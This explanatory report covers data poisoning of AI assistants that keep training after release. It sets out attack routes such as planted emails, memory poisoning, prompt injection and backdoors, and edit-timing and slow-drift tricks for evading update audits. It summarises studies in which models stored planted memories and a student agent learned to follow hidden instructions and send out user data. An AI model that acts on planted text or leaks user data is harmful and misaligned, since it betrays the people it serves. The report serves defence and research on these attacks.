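# Data Poisoning of AI Assistants That Keep Updating Their Weights After Release

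## Assistants that learn after release, and what it means to poison one

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it predicts. Most developers finish training before they release the assistant, but some keep training the model after release on the emails, documents, web pages and feedback that pass through it in use. Each round of this later training is called a continual update.

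Data poisoning means planting training data to change what a model learns. To poison a model that stops training before release, an attacker has to get at the developer's own data before training ends. Continual updates remove both the need for that access and the deadline, at least in principle, because much of what an assistant reads comes from people its owner has never met.

### Where an assistant keeps what it learns

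An assistant that reads an email giving a supplier's new bank account number can keep that number in its context window, in stored notes or in its weights. Where it keeps the number matters a great deal if the email is fraudulent.

The context window is the text a model has in front of it while it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has opened. An email the model opens stays there word for word until the session ends. An attacker can still do harm before then, usually through prompt injection, in which the email contains hidden instructions that the model follows. If the model sends a payment, the money may not be recoverable, but the attack does not change the model itself.

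Stored notes last longer. The assistant writes a line to a file, such as "supplier's account now ends in 4471", and reads the file back in later sessions. Planting false entries in this file is called memory poisoning. A false entry may resurface weeks later, when nobody remembers the email it came from, but the owner can still open the file, search for "account" and delete the entry.

Weights contain no such line. Training the model on the email shifts millions of numbers by tiny amounts to make the email's wording a little more probable, and the next update shifts many of the same numbers again to fit other texts. Conventional software keeps its database apart from its algorithms, but deep learning leaves the two "mushed together", according to Dan Biderman, a co-founder of Engram, which trains models on its customers' documents. He was speaking in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual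 Learning*, an interview by one of Engram's investors. Deleting the fraudulent email from the archive therefore does not change a model that has already trained on it.

The owner also can't simply inspect the model's weights to see what it has learned. In practice the owner asks the model questions, which can fail to reveal what it learned. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026), a proposal for personal assistants that train constantly, describes a learned document as a set of traces, each of which surfaces only when a question comes close to matching it. This is Branwen's interpretation of scattered findings. If it is roughly right, a tester can ask about supplier payments in ten ways and miss something that an eleventh would have revealed. An attacker can create this kind of gap deliberately with a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular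 trigger, such as an odd phrase in an invoice.

Accidental errors are also hard to locate in a model's weights. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) describes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on written summaries of first-person video from one person's week. Both models then made up names for the people in the video, although nobody had poisoned them. If the names had been stored in a notes file, the owner could have corrected a wrong one in seconds.

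One reason to put up with this is to save money. Engram (2026) claimed in its launch announcement that its models match or beat the leading general models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens, because they don't need to reread the same files for every question. Biderman also argues that a team's priorities and habits often appear in no single document, so a search will not find them. Branwen complains that time spent correcting a frozen model is wasted because the correction never reaches the weights.

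### One update, step by step

An update has six steps: collect, select, format, train, test and deploy. The example here is an assistant that serves one small company, with invented, round figures. Every night, the assistant uses that day's 250 training items, each about 1,000 tokens long (a page and a half of text), to update a small add-on to a model with 8 billion weights. The result is a personal model, meaning a model, or an add-on to one, trained on the data of a single user or organisation.

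Throughout the day, the assistant saves emails, shared documents, web pages it has opened, its conversations with staff and any ratings they gave. A selection program then removes duplicates, newsletters and whatever the company has barred from training, which leaves the 250 items, or about 250,000 tokens.

The data that survives must still be formatted into training examples. In the talk *Scaling Compute on Context*, Morris (2026), another of Engram's founders, explained why raw documents make poor training data. A model trained repeatedly on a small number of them can end up fitting them almost perfectly while the quality of its writing collapses, and it struggles to answer a question unless the question and answer appeared together in the training text. One remedy is to have a model write questions and answers about each document and to train on those. This makes defense harder, because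 a program that writes ten such pairs per item will also write ten for a planted item, such as a stranger's email. Those pairs will be in the assistant's own clean prose, so they will no longer look like a stranger's writing.

Training produces a candidate version, which must pass the update audit, a set of tests and inspections, before it replaces the old one. In a simple audit, the operator asks both versions the same few hundred questions and checks which answers changed. If the candidate passes, the operator deploys it and keeps a saved copy of the old version to allow a rollback (returning to an earlier saved version). Collection starts again the next morning.

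### What happens in the training step

The plainest method is next-token fine-tuning. The program runs through each text and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adds up a loss,

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Text that surprises the model therefore tends to push harder on the weights. Nothing in the formula records who wrote the text. The chief executive's tokens and an unknown sender's enter it on the same terms, unless the operator adds a weighting by source.

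Adjusting all 8 billion weights every night takes a lot of computation, so an operator may freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. LoRA, a common type of adapter, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a learned correction, which is the product of two smaller matrices, B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A) is 16, the operator trains 131,072 new weights instead of the 16.8 million in W. The operator can remove the adapter to restore the base model, but within the adapter, the effects of useful and poisoned training data are as hard to separate as they would be in the full model.

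Repeated updates can also make a model lose earlier skills. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training data into new updates. *Guardian Angels* estimates the overhead at perhaps 5% and suggests using public datasets when the original data are unavailable. But an operator who replays data the assistant took in earlier may retrain it in June on an item that someone planted in March.

Dynamic evaluation trains a model on text as it arrives instead of waiting for a nightly update. Researchers used it in the 2010s to improve the predictions of recurrent networks, which came before today's models. Branwen estimates that it takes more than three times as much computation as ordinary use, because computing the adjustments takes about twice the work of making the prediction. It also has no built-in pause between reading a text and learning from it, so an operator who wants to screen or test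 has to add one.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of its answers. A user picks the better of two answers, or clicks a thumbs-up, and training makes answers like the favoured one more likely. Some developers of coding models already train on live users' reactions.

### Who builds such assistants in 2026

Engram is the clearest commercial case. The company says it starts from strong pretrained models and uses its training compute to train them on the customer's own context. Co-founder Jessy Lin told Sequoia Capital that Engram trains per-team models, largely through adapters, and that these models should learn from documents, conversations with agents and feedback. Engram launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding. At the time, it was testing its models with Microsoft inside Microsoft 365 and with Notion, which makes workspace software, and was working with the legal AI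 company Harvey.

Engram's work was still at an early stage in August 2026. AI Engineer's *Engram*, a profile whose sources were checked that month, lists the Microsoft work as a pilot and the Notion agents as in development. The research with Harvey combines knowledge in weights with structured notes and document search, so a real product may well use several kinds of memory at once. The profile also describes Cartridges, an earlier academic method from some of the founders, which trains a compact cache of numbers to stand in for a collection of documents and can leave the base weights unchanged. For a defender, such a cache resembles an adapter because the operator can remove it whole but cannot read it. It is less clear how often Engram's customers will get updates. Biderman spoke of mixing facts into the model "at least with some cadence", which could mean nightly or much less often.

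First Person Labs is a less certain example. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reported that the seven-month-old company wants to make models more personal than existing assistants. It could do that either by keeping better notes or by training personal weights.

Branwen goes furthest, proposing a "guardian angel" that would imitate one user's personality, values and preferences. Its builder would train a general model on everything available about that user, including emails, chat logs and past sessions, and then keep training it by dynamic evaluation. When unsure, the model would ask the user and train on the answer. Several separately trained copies would help it decide when to ask. An append-only log would store the material for retraining. Branwen speculates that training preferences into the weights would make prompt injection harder. He suggests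 designing for a cost above $1,000 a month.

In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype with under 100 billion weights and a first corpus of about a gigabyte of his chat logs, essays and forum posts. He might also add emails, some 100,000 clippings, and archived PDFs and web pages. These would interest a poisoner more, because other people presumably wrote much of this material.

The large assistants mostly work differently. Hornstein reported that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. These features fit a design in which the weights stay frozen and the assistant stores notes. Biderman said that the leading laboratories are all thinking about continual learning but treat it for now as more of a product effort. Although he competes with them for attention and money, his description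 fits the features they offer. So for most people who use an assistant today, prompt injection and memory poisoning are more immediate dangers than weight poisoning. But a laboratory that trains its next model on users' conversations is also running a slow update cycle.

### Kinds of attack on a learning system

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues introduced the standard vocabulary for these attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed it in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. They sorted attacks by how the attacker gains influence, what kind of damage follows and how specific the target is.

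A causative attack influences training. For example, a vendor might send a company months of newsletters that describe a rival's product as discontinued, until the company's assistant repeats the claim unprompted. An exploratory attack only probes a finished model. For example, a fraudster might submit the same false invoice in twenty wordings to find one that the assistant marks as routine.

Poisoning attacks differ in the damage they do. An integrity attack makes the system accept something harmful as harmless while otherwise working normally. For example, the assistant might rate phishing emails from one domain as safe. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, as when planted text leads the assistant to flag half of all genuine invoices as fraud and the staff switch it off.

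Poisoning attacks can be more or less specific. A targeted attacker might try to change the answer to a single question, such as which account a certain supplier uses, while an indiscriminate attacker would accept any false payment detail in any answer.

The labels can be combined freely, so the vendor's newsletters are a causative, targeted attack on integrity. The labels fit newer attacks less well. Prompt injection doesn't alter training, so it counts as exploratory, although it does much more than probe. Memory poisoning changes later behaviour, much as a causative attack does, but doesn't change the weights.

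### An attacker with five items a day

Suppose an attacker uses ordinary channels to get 5 items a day past selection and into the small company's nightly update. That is 2% of the 250 items in each night's training batch. After 50 days the assistant has trained on 12,500 items, including 250 from the attacker. The attacker's share is still 2%, but the number of planted items has grown fiftyfold, and they now total 250,000 tokens, as much as one whole night's batch. Only experiments can settle whether the share or the number of planted items better predicts the harm.

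The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the operator asks 200 questions about a supplier and gets the attacker's preferred answer 30 times, the rate is 15%. Persistence is how much of a planted behaviour remains after later training on clean data. If the count falls from 30 to 10 after a month of clean updates, a third of the effect has persisted. Both figures need a baseline, because an unpoisoned model may also sometimes give the attacker's preferred answer. To find out how often, the operator has to put the same 200 questions to a version trained without the planted items.

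## Tracing which outside text can reach the training data

An operator can find most of the routes open to the attacker with five items a day by taking one night's training batch and tracing every passage in its 250 items back to its source. An operator who starts from the product's settings page instead tends to miss some routes, because people copy text from place to place. For example, a conversation with staff may contain a pasted web page, and a colleague's document may contain a stranger's email.

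### The list of inputs

For each input, the operator needs to know who can write to it, whether anything verifies the sender, and whether the user ever sees the text. The answers below are typical, but a company's settings may change them.

| Input | Who can write to it | Does anything verify the sender? | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Partly. Mail servers can check the sending domain, but a fraudster can register a similar one | Often not, especially newsletters and the lower half of long threads |
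| Shared documents | Anyone with edit access, which may include anyone with the link | Usually, by account. Pasted text loses its original author | The pages they open, but seldom old comments or later edits |
| Web pages | The site's owner, its commenters, and whoever buys the domain if it lapses | The browser verifies the domain but not who wrote the text | Only the visible part |
| Calendar entries | In many set-ups, anyone who can send an invitation | About as well as for email | The title and time, but rarely the full description |
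| Chat | The user, colleagues, guests and automated accounts | Usually, by account | Mostly, except in busy channels |
| Stored notes | The assistant, drawing on any of the other inputs | No, unless the note records its source | Rarely |

Results from outside software tools belong on the list too, as do users' ratings.

The last column matters because many assistants read incoming text before their users do. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) models an office agent that watches the inbox and processes each email or calendar invitation as it arrives. By the time a user deletes a suspicious message unread, it may already be in the assistant's notes. Web pages can also contain elements hidden from people that an assistant still reads.

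The operator should label each passage with its source on arrival, because the source is hard to identify after a model has rewritten the text. Defences for stored notes already do something similar. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a program that intercepts each proposed note and accepts it, quarantines it or sends it for review, partly according to how far it trusts the source. The strictest policy that Torres and colleagues tested scores the user's own statements at 1.0, internal contacts at 0.8, clients at 0.3 and untrusted outsiders at 0. An operator could attach the same kind of label to training items, although Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their scoring formulas by intuition.

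### Choosing what the model learns to predict

Not everything on the list has to become something the model learns to write. That depends on the training target, the text that training pushes the model to predict. I​t is probably the operator's most important choice, and it takes one extra term in the loss formula:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The operator sets the mask mₜ to 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and to 0 for the rest. A token with mₜ = 0 stays in the context and can still influence later predictions, but predicting it adds nothing to the loss.

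Suppose a fraudster emails the small company from an address that resembles a real supplier's. In the 1,000-token email, the fraudster asks the company to send future payments to an account ending in 4471.

If the operator trains on everything received, all 1,000 tokens enter the training data, including the account number. Nobody at the company has to believe, answer or even open the email. The same thing happens by default when someone trains on an email archive with plain next-token prediction.

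If the operator trains only on the user's own words, a fraudulent email that everyone ignores contributes nothing. But if the office manager replies, "Thanks, I've changed the account to 4471," the false number enters training as the user's own words, which the operator trusts most. The operator also has to strip out the original email quoted below the reply and decide whether a reply that the assistant drafted and the manager only sent counts as the manager's words. If the fraudster's email stays in the context but is excluded from the loss, the model may still learn to confirm account changes in response to similar emails.

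The third choice is to train on summaries or question-and-answer pairs that a model writes. A model that writes ten pairs about the email may repeatedly produce "Which account does the supplier use?" and "The one ending in 4471", without mentioning the sender's odd address. It may drop an instruction that looks suspicious, but it would probably keep a plausible account number. A more careful summary would read "an unverified sender claimed that the account had changed", but even that may not be enough. Branwen lists "negation neglect" among the odd weaknesses of fine-tuning in *Guardian Angels*, and the name suggests that a model may learn a claim from a text that denies it.

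For a small company, the safest start is probably to train on the user's own words, add documents from verified internal accounts, and leave everything else in searchable storage. But clients and suppliers write a good deal of what a company wants its assistant to know, and a model trained this way would have to look it up. In some cases, the mask gives most of the benefit with little drawback. For example, Branwen would like to store each of his old forum comments with the post it answered. Plain next-token training would teach his model to write the strangers' posts as well, whereas a mask would keep them as context only.

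### Outsiders already try to plant preferences

Companies are already trying to change what assistants remember. In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in, to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

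The researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. Every case involved a real business, one of them a security vendor, and none involved hackers or scammers. Free tools generate the buttons and are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

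These are counts of attempts. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. The prompts also targeted the assistants' stored notes rather than their weights. Still, the study establishes a commercial motive and suggests that a list of known criminals would be a poor filter. It also points to the risk that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust strangers' comments on that site.

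The buttons cause a particular problem for an operator who trains only on the user's own words. The planted request arrives in the user's session and account, in the box where the user types, so a simple program would label it as the user's. The operator therefore has to record whether a person typed a request or a link filled it in.

### How often planted memories work

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models save planted notes. It paired ordinary documents with false memories about the user to make 700 test cases, and used an automated search to find wording that would get the memories saved. When the models managed their own notes, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

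A stored memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. In later sessions, the six models' memory system retrieved the planted entry at least 90% of the time when the subject was related and at most 18% of the time when it was not. Counting every stage from the document to the changed behaviour, attacks on preferences succeeded in 41% to 74% of related sessions, depending on the model, and attacks on agent actions succeeded in 3% to 66%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They picked these from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that such attacks carry over to real products but is weak evidence of how often a new one would work.

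Torres and colleagues simulated a working week, then sent planted emails and calendar invitations, which an office assistant would normally receive, to five memory systems, each running on four models. The systems stored about 98% of the planted content, and the agents acted on it in about 60% of tests. A detector built on GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85% of the attacks worded as blunt orders but only 6% of those worded as polite false statements.

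Summarizing text before training on it can filter out some attacks, but an operator who relies on this alone will still train on many of them. In the tests by Torres and colleagues, only two systems failed to store some of the attacks, and both rewrite content before saving it. Pulipaka and colleagues compared models that saved their own notes with a separate program that monitored the conversation and selected what to keep. With the separate program, the storage rate for false preferences fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 96.2% to 86.4% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

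### From a poisoned note to poisoned weights

Some operators will want to train on the assistant's notes, which are short, tidy and already about the user. Suppose the assistant reads the fraudster's email on Monday and saves the line "supplier's account now ends in 4471". On Friday the selection program collects the week's notes. Because the line doesn't include the sender, it looks like something the company has confirmed. A model turns it into ten question-and-answer pairs, which are used in that night's training update.

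Once an assistant has trained on a note containing a false number, deleting the note does not remove the number from the weights, and the assistant can repeat it without retrieving the note. A sensible rule is to give each note the trust level of the least trusted text that went into it and to keep notes with no recorded source out of training.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that outside text can reach the training data. The experiment used records of an agent's work instead of notes. A large "teacher" model explored websites to produce examples for a smaller "student". The researchers hid an instruction in some of the pages, and the teacher sometimes followed it and sent the user's information to an outside server. A second model then labelled each record with a goal, and a third ranked the records and kept the good ones. Poisoned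 records that passed both checks made up 1,242 of about 54,000 training examples.

Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student followed the hidden instruction from 41% to 92% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents that use software tools, the rate rose from 17% to 100%, with 200 poisoned examples among 4,000. The attacker never altered the training data directly. Masking the web page's text would probably not have helped, because the student learned from what the teacher did after reading it.

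One weakness of the comparison is that the student could barely do the WebArena tasks before fine-tuning, with a success rate of 0.6%, so part of the rise may have come from getting better at following instructions of any kind. A student trained on clean records would have been a better control. The poisoned student's success rate on its ordinary tasks also rose, to 16%, so an operator who looked only at the quality of its work would have approved the update.

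### What happened with datasets from the web

Well before assistants handled email, researchers worried that outsiders could tamper with training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed two ways to do this with little money or skill.

The first uses expired domains. Large image datasets often consist of a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. In a simulation on their own copy, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

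Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule, so an attacker can time malicious edits to be included. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before the copying program reaches an article stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they thought blocks and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

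Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes, can fix part of the problem. Six datasets added them after the researchers warned the maintainers, but three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had none. Filtering by hash also discards good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others.

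Researchers have since largely accepted that outsiders can get text into web data, and now study how much text they need. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed is nearly constant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) identifies web text as a particular concern because ordinary web users cannot reach the later stages of training. But if an assistant trains every night on its owner's email, outsiders can reach that later training by sending the owner an email.

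Versions of both older tricks could work against the small company's pipeline. If the program downloads a web page again at night, it may get a different page from the one the user read. The operator can avoid this by saving the page as the user saw it. And if the collection program runs at 2 a.m., someone with edit access to a shared document can change it at 1:55 and change it back at 2:05. Waiting longer before accepting edits helps. Carlini and colleagues estimated that on Wikipedia, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The gain would likely be smaller for a company's documents, because fewer people watch them.

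### One model per customer or one for everyone

Who can attack an assistant, and who suffers, depends on whether its customers share the weights that learn.

If each customer has a personal model, an attacker has to get text into one customer's email, documents or browsing. The harm falls mainly on that customer and the people the assistant deals with on their behalf. The model holds only that customer's secrets, though it can still reveal them if the assistant writes to outsiders. If customers share the same weights, anyone who can open an account can contribute training data, and a planted preference may reach every customer, much as fake accounts can skew a service's recommendations for all its users.

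Sharing a model dilutes the attacker's text but doesn't reduce the number of planted items. Suppose 1,000 companies like the one in the example trained one model together. The nightly batch would grow from 250 items to 250,000, and the attacker's five items would shrink from 2% of it to 0.002%. After 50 days, the model would still have trained on 250 planted items. If the harm depends on that number rather than on the attacker's share of the batch, dilution gives little protection, and the same items would harm all 1,000 companies instead of one.

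Leaks are the stronger argument against sharing weights between customers. To steal data from an assistant with frozen weights, an attacker generally needs three things in the same session: private information, hostile text, and a way to send the information out. An operator can often protect the data by keeping any one of them out of the session. Shared weights that keep learning undermine this defence, because the model can learn one customer's price list in one session and a competitor can ask about it in another, possibly without using any hostile text.

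Training a separate adapter for each customer avoids most of this, because one customer's text never reaches another's weights. Adapters are small enough for one server to hold many and apply the right one to each request, which keeps most of the savings from sharing hardware. With Engram's per-team models, a middle case, competitors can't reach one another's weights, but a contractor with access to the team's documents can influence answers given to the finance director.

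A drawback of separate models is that the provider has to check every one. A provider can thoroughly audit one shared update a night, but may have to settle for a quick automated test of each update when there are a thousand personal ones.

### Would trained-in preferences stop prompt injection?

Branwen speculates that personal training would make prompt injection harder. He argues that a general chatbot has to serve anyone for any purpose, so almost any instruction in its context could be legitimate for some user. It therefore has no firm basis for refusing an email's instruction to send the passwords to a Russian address. A model that has learned one person's values and habits would have one, because that person would never send them. It would assess the email as a person assesses a phishing message. He adds that an attack that succeeds on a frozen model can be repeated, while a model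 that keeps training can learn from it.

A commenter on *Guardian Angels* accepted that crude orders would stop working but expected other attacks to replace them. An attacker could pose as a new source of information about the user's personality, or offer to teach the model how to reflect on its preferences. In the commenter's view, any persona is a thin layer over a model that mainly continues whatever text it is given, so some text will always make the model depart from the persona.

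The memory experiments mostly support the commenter's view. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories worked best when they looked like useful context, such as a user's preference or a rule about how the user works. A guardian angel would look for exactly this kind of material. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, even in set-ups that made other models more vulnerable, and the researchers suggest that safety training may be the reason. If so, training can make a model harder to manipulate, as Branwen hopes. But Claude is a general assistant, the kind he considers inherently vulnerable, so the result also suggests that personal training may not be necessary.

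Training had the opposite effect on Boisvert and colleagues' student, which became more obedient to a planted instruction because its examples showed a model obeying one. It therefore matters whose text supplies the examples, and Branwen's would include emails. His design might well stop a stranger from giving the assistant an order but still let that stranger teach it, over three months, that the user prefers a certain supplier. This route is slower, and the attacker can't easily tell whether it is working, but if it works, the planted preference becomes part of the character that was supposed to resist manipulation.

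The operator could train preferences only on what the user typed and the user's answers to the model's questions, and show the model other people's emails only as context. This would keep much of the benefit of training. To measure how much this separation helps, a researcher could train one copy of a model on a user's own words and another on the whole inbox, then attack both with the same hidden instructions and planted emails.

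## Lessons from attacks on spam filters and other self-retraining detectors

Spam filters that learn from their users' mail were probably the first personal models in wide use, and they have always trained on text from strangers. Spam and legitimate mail change over time, so a filter that stops learning gets worse. But the spam it has to learn from comes from people who want it to fail. The small company's assistant is in much the same position. Because spam filters are far simpler than language models, researchers could work out exactly why some attacks on them succeed.

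Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They considered an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on all the email its staff receive. They let the attacker write anything in the body of an email but not choose its headers, the lines that record its sender and route. The attacker could still do harm even though they assumed that every attack email would be labelled "spam" in training.

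### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes first gives each word w a raw score,

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h(w) is the share of legitimate emails that do. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. One sighting is weak evidence, so SpamBayes blends the raw score with a default:

f(w) = (k·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (k + N(w)).

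Here x is the default score, k sets how much it counts, and N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word.

To classify a new email, SpamBayes uses up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It pools their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, to get two numbers. H is close to 1 when the words are typical of spam, and S is close to 1 when they are typical of legitimate mail. The email's final score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, SpamBayes treats a score up to 0.15 as legitimate, a score above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

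Attackers can most easily shift the scores of rare words. Suppose the small company has 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a supplier's name appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and no spam, giving the name a raw score of 0. If a stranger sends 100 spam emails containing the name, it now appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.83. If the name had appeared in 2,000 legitimate emails, the same 100 spam emails would have raised its score only to about 0.05.

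A bigger mailbox doesn't necessarily help. With ten times as much mail of both kinds, but still only 20 legitimate emails naming the supplier, the score would still reach 0.83, because only legitimate emails that name the supplier can keep it down.

### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker tries to get so much legitimate mail marked as spam that people stop using the filter. The ideal attack email would contain every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues approximated it with either an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The Usenet list added slang and common misspellings.

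Nelson and colleagues tested both attacks on a public collection of email built largely from the archives of the energy company Enron. The filter began with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails built from the Usenet list, about 1% of the total, made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary attack did less damage, but they judged that either attack would make the filter useless to most people.

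The 1% figure is a little misleading because each attack email was very long. After 204 emails, the attacker had sent 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail contained. Limiting outsiders to 1% of training items therefore doesn't restrict them much unless the operator also limits the length of each item.

Careful labelling doesn't stop the attack, because the damage comes from training the filter on correctly labelled emails. Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, points out that the attack emails are unsolicited messages from unknown senders, so a person who marks them as spam is right.

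### Attacks on one expected email or one sender

The focused attack is harder to notice. A company competing for a contract might try to make the customer miss a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. After the next retraining, the filter is more likely to send the real bid to the spam folder.

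Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and attacked each one separately, using an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 emails and could guess 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the training mail, but it is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, but the attacker clearly didn't need to know the email word for word.

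In his dissertation, Nelson dropped the assumption that users always label attack mail as spam. He described a "pseudospam" attack, in which a spammer first sends harmless text, perhaps copied from newspaper articles, with headers like those of the advertisements that will follow. If users file the harmless emails as legitimate, the filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail and lets the advertisements through. By supplying less than 10% of the training mail, the attacker got almost 90% of the target spam in front of the user.

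Nelson thought this attack less plausible than the others because it relies on users filing the harmless emails as legitimate. An assistant that trains on everything it receives would learn from those emails without users filing them. A supplier could send it months of useful newsletters before sending a malicious one.

### Dropping messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. The better one, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each new email's effect on the filter before adding it to the training data. It draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails from mail it already holds. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then counts how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new email if the average increase in errors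 is large.

One defense measures how many correct classifications of legitimate mail a spam filter loses after training on a given email, and rejects the email if the loss is too large. In a test on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each version, every attack email caused an average loss of at least 6.8 correct classifications, while no ordinary spam email caused an average loss above 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

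The small training samples help because one email has much more influence in a set of 21 than in a set of 10,000. But ordinary spam also did some damage, so a milder attack could probably be mistaken for it.

RONI failed against the focused attack because the email that the attack was meant to hide had not arrived yet, and the test emails showed little of the harm. An operator could write test emails about what an attacker would probably want. The small company, for example, might include several about bids and changes of bank details, but these would help only with the targets the operator had thought of.

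The method would also take a lot of compute for a language model. Testing each of the assistant's 250 nightly items five times would take 1,250 trial training runs. Because RONI tests items separately, it could accept a group of planted texts that do little harm individually but a lot together.

The second defence moved the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure". A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort through it themselves.

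### Raising the dose a little each week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector that internet providers could use to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector learns how traffic normally varies across a network using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in data, and raises an alarm when traffic departs from those patterns. Every week it retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged.

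An attacker can poison a network flood detector by adding meaningless traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned flood. This makes traffic on that route more variable, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. Nelson's dissertation reports a test that added chaff and floods to real traffic records from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 hubs. The unpoisoned detector missed 3.67% of floods. After one week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker in this test could see traffic only at the point where the chaff entered the network.

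A more patient attacker can start with very little chaff and add slightly more each week. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues called this the Boiling Frog method, after the folktale about a frog in slowly heating water. Their 2008 paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, reported that increases of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Nelson later compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%, and found that the faster schedules worked within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

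Before it retrains, the detector removes traffic that last week's model classifies as suspicious. That model has already trained on the chaff the attacker added last week, so this week's chaff only has to look normal to a model the attacker has already influenced.

An update audit can have the same flaw if it compares each candidate only with the version it would replace. If the small company's audit allows 2 of 200 answers to change each night, 100 answers could change in 50 nights without a failed audit. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed version from several months earlier would reveal the drift, though some of it would be legitimate learning.

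Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians. Changing the 100 to 1,000 in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 raises the mean from 22 to 202 but leaves the median at 3. Similarly, a burst of chaff has only a limited effect on the new detector. They found that poisoning changed the detector little and that it worked about as well as the original on clean traffic.

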